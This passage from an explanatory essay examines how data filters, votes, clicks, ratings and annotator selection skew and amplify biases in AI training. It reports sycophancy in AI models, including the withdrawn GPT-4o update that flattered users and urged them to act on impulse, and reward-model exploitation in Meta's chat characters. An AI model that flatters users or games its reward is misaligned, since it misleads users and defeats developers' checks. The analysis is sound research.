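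A strict cut-off can also turn a small difference between groups into a larger one. Suppose two groups write the same number of pages and their quality scores have the same bell-shaped spread, but the first group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. A developer who keeps the top-scoring half of all pages will keep 54 percent of the first group's and 46 percent of the second's. A developer who keeps only the top tenth will keep 11.7 and 8.3 percent, so a page from the first group is about 40 percent more likely to be kept. Developers have a reason to be strict, because Li and colleagues found that keeping 10 percent gave better results on their main tests than keeping 15 or 20.

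The DCLM filter is still in use. Li and colleagues list Nemotron-CC, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, and OLMo 2, an openly published model, among the projects that built on their benchmark or methods. The best mixture that Badoni and colleagues tested in 2026 also relied on DCLM scores. The filter strongly preferred non-English sites in Ostendorff's comparison, although its developers had trained it on English examples. This preference probably reflects little about the sites themselves, but it shows how unpredictable such a filter can be on text unlike its training examples.

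Similar filters have drawn criticism for scoring pages on style as well as substance. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. They scored both versions with three classifiers that rate how educational a page is on a scale from 0 to 5. The average score from the classifier used to filter FineWeb-Edu, another widely used dataset, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5 and just over 7 percent of the pages moved from a rejected score to an accepted one.

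Part of the increase may have been deserved, because the rewriting model may have made some pages clearer. But the scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The classifiers also imitate a large language model's ratings, and when students rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a model's. The typical gap is probably smaller, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting. They did not test DCLM's filter, which uses different examples. With the filters they did test, someone who writes like an encyclopedia can have a better chance of reaching the training data than someone who knows just as much but writes differently.

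These filters produce a fixed skew, and a strict cut-off amplifies it in a single pass. The skew could reinforce itself if models trained on the filtered text wrote the examples for the next filter. Developers do use model-written examples, such as those in OpenHermes 2.5, but none of these studies follows a filter through several generations to test whether the skew grows.

### From frequent text to frequent answers

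Some subjects appear far more often than others in the text that survives the filters. Researchers can rarely check how this affects a model, because most developers keep their training text secret. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) did so in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, using OLMo, whose training text is public. They searched 7.4 trillion tokens for mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They then repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of a pair was more popular, and turned the answers into rankings.

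The larger model's ranking correlated with the number of mentions at 0.795, and the smaller model's at 0.737. Mentions correlated with views of the corresponding Wikipedia pages at 0.755. The overall figures are high partly because the researchers used only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned items of each type. The larger model's correlation was 0.51 among the most mentioned items alone and 0.31 among the least mentioned.

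The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. Real fame leads people to write about something, but it could also shape a model's judgement in other ways, such as through text that describes a singer as world-famous. Mozafari and colleagues also compared mentions with the models' judgements and with page views, but this does not show directly whether the judgements follow mentions more closely than they follow page views. Establishing cause would require adding or removing mentions and retraining the model.

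A formal argument suggests how a model might exaggerate differences in frequency. It concerns softmax, a function that turns raw scores into shares that add up to 1. Each option's share is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, so adding a fixed amount to one option's score multiplies its share relative to the others. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) applies this to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier item in the input contributes to the next prediction. In the paper's model, item *a* receives (*n*ₐ/*n*ᵦ) × *e*^(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ) times as much attention as item *b*, where *n* is the number of times an item appears and *s* is its score.

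If the scores are equal, attention matches frequency. But a frequent item is the correct answer more often in training, and each time, training adjusts the model in its favour. If *a* appears twice as often as *b* and its score is 0.5 higher, it receives 2 × *e*^0.5, or about 3.3, times as much attention as *b*. Han and colleagues prove that this amplification occurs when the items start equal, the current context suits both about equally well, and later training does not cancel the early lead.

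The last condition is important because later training might well cancel the lead. Han and colleagues also analysed a single attention component of a system that recommends products or videos, using a simpler training objective than the usual one. The usual objective for language models rewards accurate frequencies. If a phrase continues one way 60 percent of the time and another way 40 percent, a model does best on average by predicting exactly those proportions. Softmax alone therefore does not force a language model to amplify majorities.

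Amplification can still occur in a single pass, when the model generates text. To make the output more predictable, developers often divide the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 60 and 40 percent become about 69 and 31 percent. At a temperature close to 0, the more common continuation appears nearly every time.

The amount of text about a subject is also a poor measure of what people want or believe. Counting mentions does not separate praise from condemnation, so a thousand articles debunking a rumour add a thousand mentions of it. People write a great deal about scandals and products for sale, and much less about things they take for granted. Someone may also find a view well expressed and still reject it. The amount of text about an idea affects whether a model knows it and how readily the model produces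 it, but finding out which answers people endorse requires asking them.

### Languages as a case of feedback

The distribution of languages on the web is the clearest candidate for a feedback loop at this stage. Roy and Roy (2026), in *Structural Silence*, describe the usual account. A language with more text on the web gets better models, which attract more users, research and investment, and these lead to further development in that language. English accounts for about half of all web content. Bengali has roughly 285 million speakers, nearly 4 percent of the world's population, but less than 0.5 percent of web content. If influence were exactly proportional to the amount of text, Bengali speakers' share of influence would be at most about a seventh of their share of the population.

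Bengali text is also harder for models to use. Most systems for splitting text into tokens were designed around the Latin alphabet and break Bengali words into many small pieces. In an illustration by Roy and Roy, an English error message takes 5 tokens and its Bengali translation takes 13. A model trained on equal numbers of English and Bengali tokens would therefore still have less Bengali content to learn from. Roy and Roy present the cycle as well understood, but they do not measure it.

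The best data on growth come from Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026). They used archived copies of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to count the models available in each language every December from 2020 to 2025. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola and Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four. The Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality used for the Music Lab songs, was 0.91 across languages, and 0.97 when they counted only models and datasets made for a single language.

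The number of speakers explains only part of this. Among languages with at least one model, a language with ten times as many speakers has about twice as many models on average. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with around 31 million. A model's presence on the site shows that someone made an effort, but the model may work badly. However, Occhini and colleagues found a similar concentration when they counted published tests for each language.

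Occhini and colleagues conclude that the growing concentration suggests a self-reinforcing cycle. That is plausible, since languages that already had many models gained the most, as preferential attachment predicts. But wealth, universities and government support also last for years and could produce the same pattern without any feedback. Occhini and colleagues themselves found that social and economic conditions help predict a language's later progress, even after allowing for the AI resources it already had. Nobody has yet run an equivalent of the false-vote experiments by giving new models or text to randomly chosen languages and watching whether more followed.

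So even for languages, the loop is likely but unproven, and policy can counter an early lead. Finnish and several Saami languages have far more models than expected from their numbers of speakers, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages.

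## Votes, clicks and ratings as reward

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, regardless of what readers thought of it. Votes, clicks and ratings record readers' reactions, so developers also use them to reward a model for responses that people liked. Research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, products or posts to show each user, gives the clearest account of the risks. A recommender ranks the available items, shows the user the top of the list and records the user's clicks. The operator then retrains it on those clicks, and the cycle repeats. A click therefore reflects the previous ranking as well as the user's taste, because users can click only on items they were shown.

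### The recommender loop

Two biases drive this loop. Position bias is people's tendency to choose items because they are near the top of a list. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) logged what 309 volunteers did on Reddit for a year and found that a user was about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. Posts near the top may also be better, so position probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Popularity bias is a ranking's tendency to favour popular items more than people's preferences justify, for example by recommending a hit film to someone who has shown no interest in hits.

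Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. To choose from a list, each user multiplied how much they expected to like the *n*th item by *n*^−0.8, which is about 0.16 for the tenth item. So a user would pick the tenth item over the first only if they expected to like it more than six times as much.

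When the recommender trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the level that perfect recommendations would produce. When it retrained after every round, their choices kept converging beyond that level, with no matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. All four ordinary recommendation methods in the study had this effect. The users who fell furthest short of what perfect recommendations would have given them had generally become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because the small set of numbers a recommender uses to summarise everyone's taste fits theirs badly.

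A second simulation started from a million real ratings of 3,706 films on the recommendation site MovieLens. Women made up 28 percent of the users and gave 25 percent of the ratings. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, adding simulated users' picks to the data after each round. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose. Women's recorded tastes moved towards the initial average of all users, which men's ratings dominated, and ended up further from their starting point than men's did.

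The simulation probably exaggerates this drift, because users picked films by their place in the list and never refused one they disliked. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users had their own tastes and their behaviour still converged, so the basic result doesn't depend on that simplification. However, most of the evidence that popularity bias grows over time comes from simulations. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, also cites simulations for this claim.

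The more old data the operator keeps, the more slowly the loop runs, just as each new ball matters less in a fuller urn. If the data contain *D* ratings and a round adds *K* more for films that are on average *θ* more popular, the average popularity in the data rises by *Kθ*/(*D* + *K*). With a million old ratings and one new rating from each of MovieLens's 6,040 users, the rise is 0.6 percent of *θ*. If the operator trains only on the latest round, the rise is the full *θ*.

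### What people click and what they say they want

A click is also a doubtful guide to what people want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what people want to see for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown first. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The users then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order.

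Twitter's ranking showed users tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards their political opponents (by 0.24) than a chronological ranking did. Users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that users liked it better.

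Asking people what they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues built a timeline from the tweets users said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility but possibly more views users already agreed with. The participants were Americans recruited through a site for paid online work. Each comparison was a snapshot, so the study cannot show whether the gap widens as a platform retrains.

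### Votes as preference pairs

Votes on answers seem a better signal than clicks, because a voter means to express an opinion. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic turned scores from Reddit and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, into preference pairs, in which the response with the higher score counts as the one people preferred. Old votes thus give a reward model a huge number of judgements at almost no cost. But if a developer records only which response won, a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

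On Stack Exchange, feedback can turn a small lead into a large one in two ways, both of which are cumulative advantage in the strict sense. By default, the site sorts answers by votes, so early votes make an answer more visible, as they do for posts on Reddit. Votes also earn the author reputation points and badges, which appear beside the author's later answers and can attract votes to those.

In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to measure these effects. Good writers earn many votes and many badges, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that badges attract votes. The researchers therefore looked for instrumental variables, which are factors that shift, say, an answer's position but have no other connection with its votes. Any change in votes that follows such a shift must then come from the position. By this method, gold badges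 had 1.6 to 2.2 times the effect that an ordinary statistical model implied, and an answer's initial position had up to 1.9 times the implied effect. Early votes had a smaller effect than the ordinary model implied. No one can confirm from the data that an instrument has no other connection with votes, so these estimates depend on the researchers' arguments that it has none.

Dev and colleagues also cite Gilbert's finding that Reddit users overlooked 52 percent of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Resubmitting the same link is about as close as a real site comes to the repeated histories of Music Lab, and the finding suggests that many low scores reflect a lack of attention.

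In *Cura*, He, Gordon and colleagues (2023) used the records of Reddit users who had chosen to make their votes public. The most active 10 percent cast 86 percent of the nearly two million votes, or about 55 times as many per person as the rest. If every vote has the same influence on a reward model, the most active tenth has an effective weight of 8.6 among these voters, the rest have about 0.16, and readers who never vote have none. People who publish their votes may be unusual, so the exact figures may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

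This concentration matters if active voters' tastes differ from everyone else's. To test how much the choice of voters matters, He and colleagues trained a model to predict how particular users would vote and used it to build alternative feeds for r/teenagers, a large forum. The feed based on people active in a feminist forum differed clearly from the one based on people active in a men's rights forum. In a field experiment, participants could tell which group's votes had shaped a feed.

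Voters also don't always read what they vote on. In a year of Reddit logs from Glenski and colleagues, participants voted on 41,540 posts, and 73 percent of the time they hadn't opened the post or its comments. The problem is probably smaller for comments and answers, whose text usually appears beside the voting buttons.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic, or too inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

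The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.7 points. If its weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, even though both signals still give the same scores.

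Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But it did well on the standard automated tests and in an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of a small group of users trying the new version with that of everyone else. OpenAI released the update because those users seemed to like it. Its A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company was checking the model partly with the same kind of rating it had just trained the model to earn. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

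This is the company's own early assessment, and it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and added that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. The episode looks like a single round of amplification, since OpenAI withdrew the model before more ratings could build on it.

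### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeated a similar process over 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing a version, the team sampled users' conversations and asked annotators which of two responses was more engaging. It then trained reward models on the annotators' answers and used those models to train the next version.

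The stated goal was engagement. Seven of the eight versions Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024 raised both of its engagement measures in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much active users did with them. The tests are good evidence that people used the characters more, but they don't show that people were glad to, and the Twitter study is a reason not to assume they were.

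Meta also trained models to predict users' own signals, such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found several biases in these signals:

- Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the signal favoured long answers over useful questions.
- They tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the signal favoured flattery.
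- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings from the type of conversation and ignore the quality of the response.
- Ratings also reflected the mood of earlier messages.

The team kept user signals out of reinforcement learning, which would have exploited these patterns. The signals served only as an extra score for picking the best of several generated responses to use as training examples. Annotators' comparisons remained the main reward.

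Those comparisons did not prevent every failure. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7 percent of the reward model's comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7 percent on conversations from internal testing. Real users used it only slightly more regularly than its predecessor, and active users used it 2.9 percent less. The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably, and afterwards tried to keep reward-model win rates below 65 percent.

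Version 12 also used far more emojis. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis before the reward model scored the responses, but the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model imitating earlier messages in the conversation. Earlier versions of the model wrote many of those messages, so a habit can carry over from one version to the next even if it isn't rewarded.

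Meta capped each character at 3 percent of the sampled conversations. Without a cap, a popular character would provide more training data, which could improve the model's performance in that role and make the character even more popular. The cap weakens this loop, but it also gives the character's users less weight. If a character had 20 percent of all conversations, its users would still supply at most 3 percent of the sample.

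The reward model favoured English responses even when users wrote in Hindi, and the characters often replied in English. After the team added examples and comparisons to correct this, the failure rate on a difficult test set fell from 75 to 1.5 percent. Such an imbalance can be easy to fix once a developer looks for it.

Meta has a commercial reason to train on prompts from the latest version's users, because doing so raised the amount of use by 10.6 percent compared with training on prompts from earlier versions. But people who have stopped using the characters send no new prompts, so the newest data increasingly come from those who liked the previous version enough to stay. Nie and colleagues did not test whether this narrowed the range of tastes the model served.

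### Unequal shares of Chatbot Arena's votes

Developers can also collect votes through Chatbot Arena, a third-party site where visitors enter a prompt, compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce an influential ranking and can also serve as preference data. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7 percent between them.

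Exposure explains much of the gap. On some days, the Arena included models from OpenAI or Google in up to 34 percent of contests, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It also retired open models more often and let a few developers privately test many unreleased versions. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4.

Private testing gives a developer more data, and it can also raise the developer's score through luck. If a developer enters 27 identical models and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high on average, and the developer can publish that score alone.

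Having more data can also give a model an advantage. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test made of similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. This suggests a loop in which models with more exposure get more data, which raises their rank and brings them still more exposure. The last step is plausible but unproven, because strong models from large companies might get more exposure whatever their rank.

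Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the Arena, and they say their experience there prompted the study. Their figures estimate how much data each developer could obtain, but a developer may not have trained on all of it. In December 2024, after Cohere asked about the differences, the Arena's organisers published a policy committing them to a consistent sampling rate, but Singh and colleagues report that they continued to see disparities.

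The imbalance mainly affects which companies can learn from the Arena's visitors. It does not make one visitor's vote count more than another's on the site. But when developers train on these votes to climb the ranking, Arena visitors gain influence over models that many other people use.

### Where sycophancy comes from

The GPT-4o episode fits a common explanation of sycophancy, in which people reward agreement, so training on their preferences makes models agreeable. Yang, Zehr and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The developers had released a copy of each model from every stage of training, so the researchers could measure sycophancy before and after training on preference data.

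Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. One test measured how often a model giving personal advice validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. The average rate across the three models was 47 percent after pretraining, 78 percent after fine-tuning on example responses and 79 percent after preference training. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It made two of the three models less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

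These results make preference data a less likely cause of sycophancy, but they don't rule it out. Other language models wrote many of the example responses, and those models had probably been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from human ratings. In all three models' preference data, the chosen responses were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. The study did not test a reward based on live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, like the one OpenAI had added.

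In the idealised model in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), stronger preference training increases or reduces sycophancy depending on which kind of response the reward favours. Training multiplies the probability of each response by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the response's reward and *β* is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time before training, and agreeing responses all score one point higher than correcting ones. Agreement rises to 54 percent with *β* = 1 and to 90 percent with *β* = 3. If correcting responses score one point higher instead, agreement falls to 14 and 2 percent.

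Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief or responses that correct it. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model generate several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

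The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. If preference training makes a model more sycophantic on some prompts and less on others, the overall change can be small, as Yang and colleagues found. There may also have been little room for an increase, because after fine-tuning on examples, their models already sided with the user's stated opinion 80 to 92 percent of the time.

Who rates the answers may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and Chatbot Arena's votes both come from the person who wrote the prompt, while most votes on a Stack Exchange answer come from other readers. One could test this directly by training two models on ratings of the same answers, one with ratings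 from the people who asked the questions and the other with ratings from uninvolved readers.

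## Annotator pools: who is hired, who is kept and whose labels count

Unlike voters on a public site, paid annotators usually can't copy one another's choices. But a few dozen people may supply most of the comparisons, and the developer decides who they are. An annotator's influence depends on how many comparisons they make and how the developer's quality checks affect their labels.

### Recruitment

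OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Most of the prompts they worked on came from OpenAI's customers. For much of the project, OpenAI picked those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the company's network influenced the prompts as well as the answers.

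*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of how much the choice of annotators matters, with 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts and used a slider to rate responses from up to four models, drawn from a set of 21. The recruitment site, Prolific, has few workers outside Europe and North America, so the researchers ran separate studies in 33 countries, with quotas to balance the world's regions. For Britain and the United States, they used samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender.

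The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of this may be chance, since rankings from random groups of 100 participants also varied a good deal. Rankings also depended on the subject of the conversation, with Zephyr 7B doing well on controversial subjects but poorly when participants could talk about anything.

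Kirk and colleagues then simulated choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew a small group of participants, picked the model that the group liked best, and measured how well it suited other people. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the whole sample rated poorly. Models chosen by 100 American men generally suited the American sample less well than models chosen by a representative group of 100. A group of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the sample as a whole than a representative group did, but non-white participants were worse off, which the average alone doesn't show.

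American participants picked even the most popular model first only 45 percent of the time when it was offered. So even if a perfectly representative group chose one of these models for everyone, most people would get a model they would not have picked. The participants were paid online workers, more often white, Western and educated than the world's population. The researchers compared finished models and did not train new ones on each group's ratings, so the study doesn't show how much a different pool would change a model in training.

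### Screening by agreement

Early experiments gave developers a reason to test annotators before relying on them. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers bought labels from Scale AI. Annotators picked the best of four responses, so agreement by chance would be 25 percent. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, but with the annotators only 38 or 46 percent of the time, depending on the task.

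In a later project on summaries, researchers gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that these annotators agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Most of the comparisons were between two summaries, where guessing gives 50 percent. When the researchers had discussed the comparisons beforehand, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. High agreement can therefore come from discussion rather than from the answer being obvious.

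Screening annotators by agreement has since become common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard criteria, agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank responses, and looked for about 75 percent agreement with its own researchers on each task. Candidates also answered sensitive prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech for. OpenAI could not legally select contractors by demographic group, so it used this last question to look for a team with broad knowledge.

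A cut-off of this kind can remove most of a minority even when the difference in taste is modest. Suppose 70 percent of candidates agree with the researchers on an average of 80 percent of comparisons, and the other 30 percent agree on an average of 70 percent. In a test of 100 comparisons with a strict pass mark of 75, about 91 percent of the first group pass and about 16 percent of the second. The second group then makes up 7 percent of those hired, about a quarter of its share of the candidates.

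InstructGPT's results suggest a milder effect. OpenAI also hired annotators from the same companies without screening them, and they ranked the models much as the screened annotators did. Reward models trained on labels from four fifths of the screened annotators predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the annotators in the training data. So the screened annotators' preferences were not very unusual. However, only about 8 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for an opinion, and people probably differ less over how to summarise an email than over politics.

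The researchers acknowledged that they had also aligned the model to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases. A screening test based on the researchers' answers adds to this influence.

### Who does most of the work

Once hired, annotators gain influence by labelling more. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic invited American workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to label data. Roughly 20 of the most prolific workers produced about 80 percent of the data, or 4 percent each on average. Anthropic gave every comparison equal weight in training.

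Anthropic selected these workers for their writing rather than screening them by agreement. Its researchers read the busiest workers' conversations with the model and kept working throughout the project with those who wrote in varied and sophisticated ways, conjecturing that good writers would also be good judges. This method leaves more room for dissent, and the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time. But it favours fluent writers, and payment by the task favours fast workers.

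Concentrating the work among a few annotators is most harmful if they have habits that a model can learn. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of questions or sentences written by paid workers. In one of them, OpenBookQA, a single worker out of 84 wrote 24 percent of the 5,457 questions. A model could often recognise the most productive workers from their writing alone. On OpenBookQA, a model's accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower when it was tested on workers whose writing it had not seen in training than when the data was split at random.

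The effect was small or inconsistent in the largest dataset, where 380 workers had written about 400,000 examples. Comparisons should also reflect an annotator's personal style less than written sentences do, because the annotator only chooses between texts that a model wrote. The drop of about three points for InstructGPT's reward models fits this. Still, a reward model can learn the tastes of an annotator who labels many comparisons, such as a preference for long answers, without being able to identify the annotator.

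### Does an early lead in hiring grow?

Annotation work could produce cumulative advantage in the strict sense. A worker with good ratings qualifies for more tasks, which bring more ratings. Developers keep the annotators they already know. Those annotators become more familiar with the instructions and agree more closely with the researchers, which is a reason to hire them again. A newcomer with the same ability has no record. If this happens, small differences in early luck could decide who supplies most of the labels years later.

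The loop is plausible, but there is little evidence on whether it exists or how strong it is. Anthropic's "master" qualification and preferred-worker list show that reputation affects access to work, but not that gaps between workers widen over time. Reliable annotators may simply earn good ratings at every stage. A researcher could test this by giving randomly chosen new workers an early good rating and tracking their later work, much as van de Rijt and colleagues did with reviews on Epinions.

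Published records are of limited help. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. In a check on 41 other papers, the model matched the answers people had agreed on about 80 percent of the time, roughly as often as two people matched each other.

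The papers described how annotators were recruited for 90.4 percent of the tasks and their expertise for 86.5 percent, but their language proficiency for only 24.0 percent and their training for 18.7 percent. Pay and demographic details were often missing too. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech, where an annotator's background matters most, were no more thorough overall. Studies that used people to judge a model's output gave less detail than studies that built datasets. The true rates may be lower, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned annotation prominently, and their figures don't cover data that companies keep private.

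### How agreement becomes a weight

When several annotators label the same item, a developer can count their votes equally or give more weight to the ones who seem reliable. Most methods of the second kind descend from one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together:

1. Guess the right answer to each item, for example from the share of votes.
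2. Score each rater by how often they match the current guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to raters with high scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

When a question has two possible answers, a rater who is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds of the answer they choose by *p*/(1 − *p*). A rater who is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and one who is right half the time has no effect.

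Suppose ten raters judge the same 100 pairs of responses and all agree on 80. On the other 20, which concern a question of values, the same seven raters prefer one response and the same three prefer the other. The first guess gives the majority's choice a 70 percent chance of being right on each disputed pair. Each of the seven then scores (80 + 20 × 0.7)/100, or 94 percent, and each of the three scores (80 + 20 × 0.3)/100, or 86 percent. The odds in favour of the majority's choice on a disputed pair become (0.94/0.06)⁷ ÷ (0.86/0.14)³, or about a million to one. In the next round, the seven score almost 100 percent and the three score 80 percent.

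A simple majority vote would have given the same answers on those 20 pairs. The results can differ when the scores are applied to other items. Suppose that only five of the raters judge the next disputed pair, including all three dissenters. The dissenters now have a majority of three to two. But if the other two, who belong to the original majority, each have a reliability of 99 percent, the odds favour their choice by 99² to 4³, or about 150 to 1, so their choice still wins.

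If the question were factual, this could be what a developer wants, because three raters who share a misconception should not decide an item's label just because they were all assigned to it. But the calculation assumes a right answer and treats raters' mistakes as independent. Three people making independent mistakes would almost never differ from the others on the same 20 pairs, so the pattern suggests a shared view, which the basic method cannot represent.

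This feedback happens within one calculation on a fixed set of labels. It becomes cumulative advantage over time if the developer also uses the scores to decide who gets more work.

### Removing suspected spammers

Developers also use agreement to find spammers, people who click through tasks without trying. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when honest people disagree in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They looked at 22 datasets and found only two that kept labels from known spammers alongside everyone else's. One contained 123 people's safety ratings of 350 items, and its creators had identified 19 spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, about their experiences.

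The researchers scored annotators with three common methods and removed those with the lowest scores. Cohen's kappa measures how often two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. CrowdTruth also measures agreement, but penalises annotators less for disagreeing on ambiguous items. MACE assumes each label is either the correct answer or spam, and estimates how often each annotator spams.

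Removing the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent worked best. With every method, removing more than about 5 percent moved the average label away from the genuine annotators' average. In the workers' survey, no cut-off separated spammers from non-spammers more accurately than assuming everyone was honest. Spammers made up 15 percent of one dataset and 19 percent of the other, so a safe cut-off left most of them in.

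The methods failed partly because they are suited to detecting random clicking, which works well against artificial spammers but not real ones. Most real spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and the recognisable ones tended to repeat the same answer, which made them less random than honest annotators. Someone who always picks the most common answer also agrees with other people more often than an honest dissenter does. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using evidence such as the time spent on each task or answers to questions with a known answer. Two datasets are too few to establish 5 percent as a general limit, and neither contained comparisons between responses.

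### The case for discounting unreliable labels

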